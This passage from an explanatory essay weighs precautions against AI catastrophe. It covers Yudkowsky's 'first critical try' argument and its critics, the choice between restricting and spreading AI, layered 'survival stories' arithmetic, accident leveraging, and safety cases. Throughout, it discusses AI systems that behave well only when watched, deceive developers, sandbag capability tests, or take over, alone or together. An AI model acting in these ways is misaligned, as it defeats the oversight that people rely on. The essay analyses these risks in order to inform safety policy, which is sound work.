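| Wide testing and gradual release | Reveals faults while they are cheap to fix | May show only good behaviour, and gives the system more access |
| Liability | Gives developers a reason to prevent harm | Comes too late for a disaster that nobody recovers from |
| Limits on capability and access before release | Delay useful products and the lessons of using them | Reduce the damage a system can do even if every test missed its aims |

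### The "first try" argument

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky expects people to get only one chance at the hardest part of aligning a very capable AI. They would face this "first critical try" with ideas that nobody had yet improved by trial and error. He doesn't call alignment impossible for scientists with 100 years and unlimited retries.

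He makes the case more fully in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), using examples from engineering and war. In November 1982, NASA sent new battery software to its Viking 1 lander on Mars. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could not receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. NASA understood the physics very well when it launched the Mars Observer ten years later, but it lost the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The probable cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up over 11 months in zero gravity. No test on Earth could fully reproduce those conditions. France built the Maginot Line to apply the lessons of the First World War, but the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French planners had thought possible, and France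 fell before it could extend the line.

Applied to AI, the argument is that people can safely experiment only on systems too weak to overpower them, and a system that reasons well will know it is too weak and have reason to behave. Every safe experiment therefore differs from the dangerous case in the most important respect, whether the AI could win. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust him with a billion. He accepts that people will learn from weaker systems, but denies that they will learn enough. He also isn't reassured that most mistakes will be minor, because surviving many small mistakes wouldn't give people a second chance after a fatal one.

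His examples are less one-sided than he suggests. Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years before the fatal update. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by learning from similar, lower-stakes work. He adds that having only one try isn't frightening in itself. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water gets only one try if it contains a deadly poison, but it almost never does.

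The argument therefore also depends on the claim that safe experiments teach people too little about dangerous AI. Yudkowsky makes this claim with good reason, since a hostile AI, unlike leaking fuel, might behave better when engineers are watching.

### Will smaller failures come first?

Yudkowsky's critics mostly expect less serious failures to come first and to teach people a lot. The LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability* collects several of their statements. Christiano expects a lot of useful feedback from experiments and trial and error. Sam Marks writes that AI systems may start deceiving people before they can do it well, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Carlsmith thinks people might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that.

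The break-ins of 2026 support this reply, because they gave developers limited failures to study. But if developers retrain a model each time they catch it deceiving them, they may stop catching it either because it has become honest or because it has become good at deception. Early failures are good evidence of a problem, but if the failures later stop, developers can be much less sure that they have fixed it.

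One reader observed that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and succeeded. An AI that wanted to seize power might have only one try too, since people would probably shut it down after a failed attempt. It would wait if it judged its chances well, but if it overestimated them, it might attack too early and warn people.

Both sides agree that people will learn something from weak systems, but they dispute how much of it will apply to strong ones. Another reader complained that Yudkowsky's essay offers no way to estimate this, and the replies don't offer one either. Carlsmith would rather avoid one version of the critical try by keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over even if it tried.

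### Restricting powerful AI or spreading it

One possible precaution is to let very few organisations build powerful AI, and another is to make sure that many have it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this choice as a dilemma in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. If only a few companies hold powerful AI, governments can watch them, which might contain a hostile superintelligence. But restriction also concentrates power, which is dangerous if the main threat comes from people using AI for their own ends. Spreading AI widely makes society more resilient, but could release a system that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise would work, because some measures that reduce one danger increase the other.

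Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They reject most restrictions on who can have powerful AI, such as licences to build it and bans on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs are falling, they expect enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, while criminals ignored the licences. Restrictions might also leave many products relying on the same model, so that one flaw could expose all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And only researchers inside a few companies would have the access they need to make the most advanced systems safer.

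They also think the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is selling insurance or stealing passwords, but an email filter can look for signs of fraud. A terrorist who gets instructions from an AI still needs dangerous materials, which governments can restrict.

This is a strong case against permanent restrictions, but a weaker one against using restrictions to buy time. Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to promote open models cautiously and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A government can at least lift an unnecessary restriction, though the companies that benefited from it may by then be hard to displace.

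Spreading AI among many people may also give those people less power than it seems to. Carlsmith points out that stopping a superintelligent hacker might take a superintelligent defender. If people depend on some AI systems to restrain others, the systems might together be capable of taking over even if none could do it alone. They might not need to coordinate in advance, because a war or a natural disaster could give many of them an opportunity at the same time. Two escapes in the same week would be harder to deal with than two escapes six months apart.

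### Four layers of protection

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to see how different protections combine. They describe four "survival stories", any one of which would be enough to save humanity:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
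- *Alignment*: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

They treat the stories as slices of Swiss cheese, a standard picture in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and disaster happens only if it gets through all of them. By "destruction" they mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Its probability is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later layer fails once the earlier ones have failed. If every layer has a 50% chance of holding, the result is:

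0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Someone who gives each layer a 90% chance of working gets a total risk of 0.01%, and someone who gives each 10% gets 66%. Cappelen and his co-authors argue that moderate optimism isn't enough to make the danger negligible. To keep the total risk at 5% or below, a person who is 80% sure that one of the plateaus will hold must also be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work.

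Each figure has to be conditional on the earlier ones, as with Carlsmith's premises. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, supposes that half the chance of oversight working depends on using aligned AI to watch other AI. If alignment has failed, oversight's chance of working falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. This doesn't refute the formula, which already allows for such connections, but it shows that "50% each" is not a neutral guess.

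A shared cause can matter even more. Suppose there is an even chance of fierce competition between developers. If competition is fierce, a ban, alignment and oversight each have only a 10% chance of working; otherwise, each has a 90% chance. Each still works half the time on average. But if a technical plateau has an independent 50% chance, all four layers fail together about 18% of the time, nearly three times as often as in the original calculation.

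The estimate could also be too high, because there may be other ways to survive. Leonard Dung suggested that aligned AI systems could restrain misaligned ones. Replying to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth story and give a simple argument for it. Suppose a superintelligent AI has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, people have an even chance of losing everything. If there are many, about half will be aligned, and people might keep about half of all resources if the two groups bargain instead of fighting.

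That favours spreading AI among several groups, but the groups might fight, the misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity, or the aligned systems might be less capable than the misaligned ones. The argument also assumes that the systems differ from one another. If developers trained all of them by the same flawed method, they might all be misaligned, leaving no aligned system to bargain on people's behalf.

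### When one precaution weakens another

A successful precaution can prevent a disaster that would have led people to adopt a stronger precaution. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research. By 2040 developers have built a more powerful AI that gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

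They conclude that people who hope for a ban should prepare to use accidents to get one, a strategy they call *accident leveraging*. They stress that this doesn't mean causing accidents. They think the strategy may favour holding companies liable after an accident over requiring a licence before release, since liability is less likely to prevent the accident. Fear of a hostile superintelligence here leads to a policy that the accident model also recommends, for almost the opposite reason.

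The scenario shows that safety work could have this downside, but not that it usually does. Preventing a disaster saves the people it would have killed, while a ban might never come or might not last. Grossi adds that a failed ban could make things worse. He suggests that after the major nuclear accidents, research money dried up and the world kept using older, less safe reactors. If a ban on AI research held for a while and then broke down, people might have only outdated methods for controlling a powerful AI.

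### Safety cases and OpenAI's framework

Some precautions combine elements of both models. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries, which is where the accident model comes from. The method also puts the burden of proof on developers before deployment, as the hostile-agent model calls for.

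Whether a safety case would help against a hostile agent depends on what it has to show. An engineer might argue that a valve will hold at a given pressure, while an AI developer could argue that a model has no wish to do harm, or that it couldn't do much harm even if it tried. That last claim is probably easier to check, because testers can tell the model to attack its own safeguards, though it might hold back. Cappelen and colleagues mention research in which models pretended to be less capable than they were in order to avoid closer scrutiny.

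OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also combines the two. OpenAI published it on 28 May to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework describes risk assessments for released models and "in some cases" for models used only internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight.

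The provision on internal use fits the hostile-agent model better than the accident model, because most ordinary products do little harm to the public before they go on sale. Checks that apply only before a public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened about six weeks after OpenAI published the framework.

### Measures that both models support

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposals for resilience into four groups and hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on three of them. These three include early warning systems, requirements to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, more technical expertise in government, and stronger defences against known risks. Only the fourth group, which includes releasing open models and encouraging competition, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

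Reporting helps under either model. It shows engineers which faults are common, and it may expose a deceptive system while the system is still bad at deceiving people. But a report is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. According to a reader of *Irretrievability*, at least two people had worked out before 1986 how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. Their reports were secret, and the control room didn't display a figure that operators needed to recognise the danger.

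The two sides would still disagree about whether these measures are enough. Yudkowsky thinks competent engineers would not try to build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, however good the reporting. But he has no reason to oppose stronger defences outside the AI, which are useful even if nobody knows the system's goals. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whether a faulty update or a hostile AI shuts them down.
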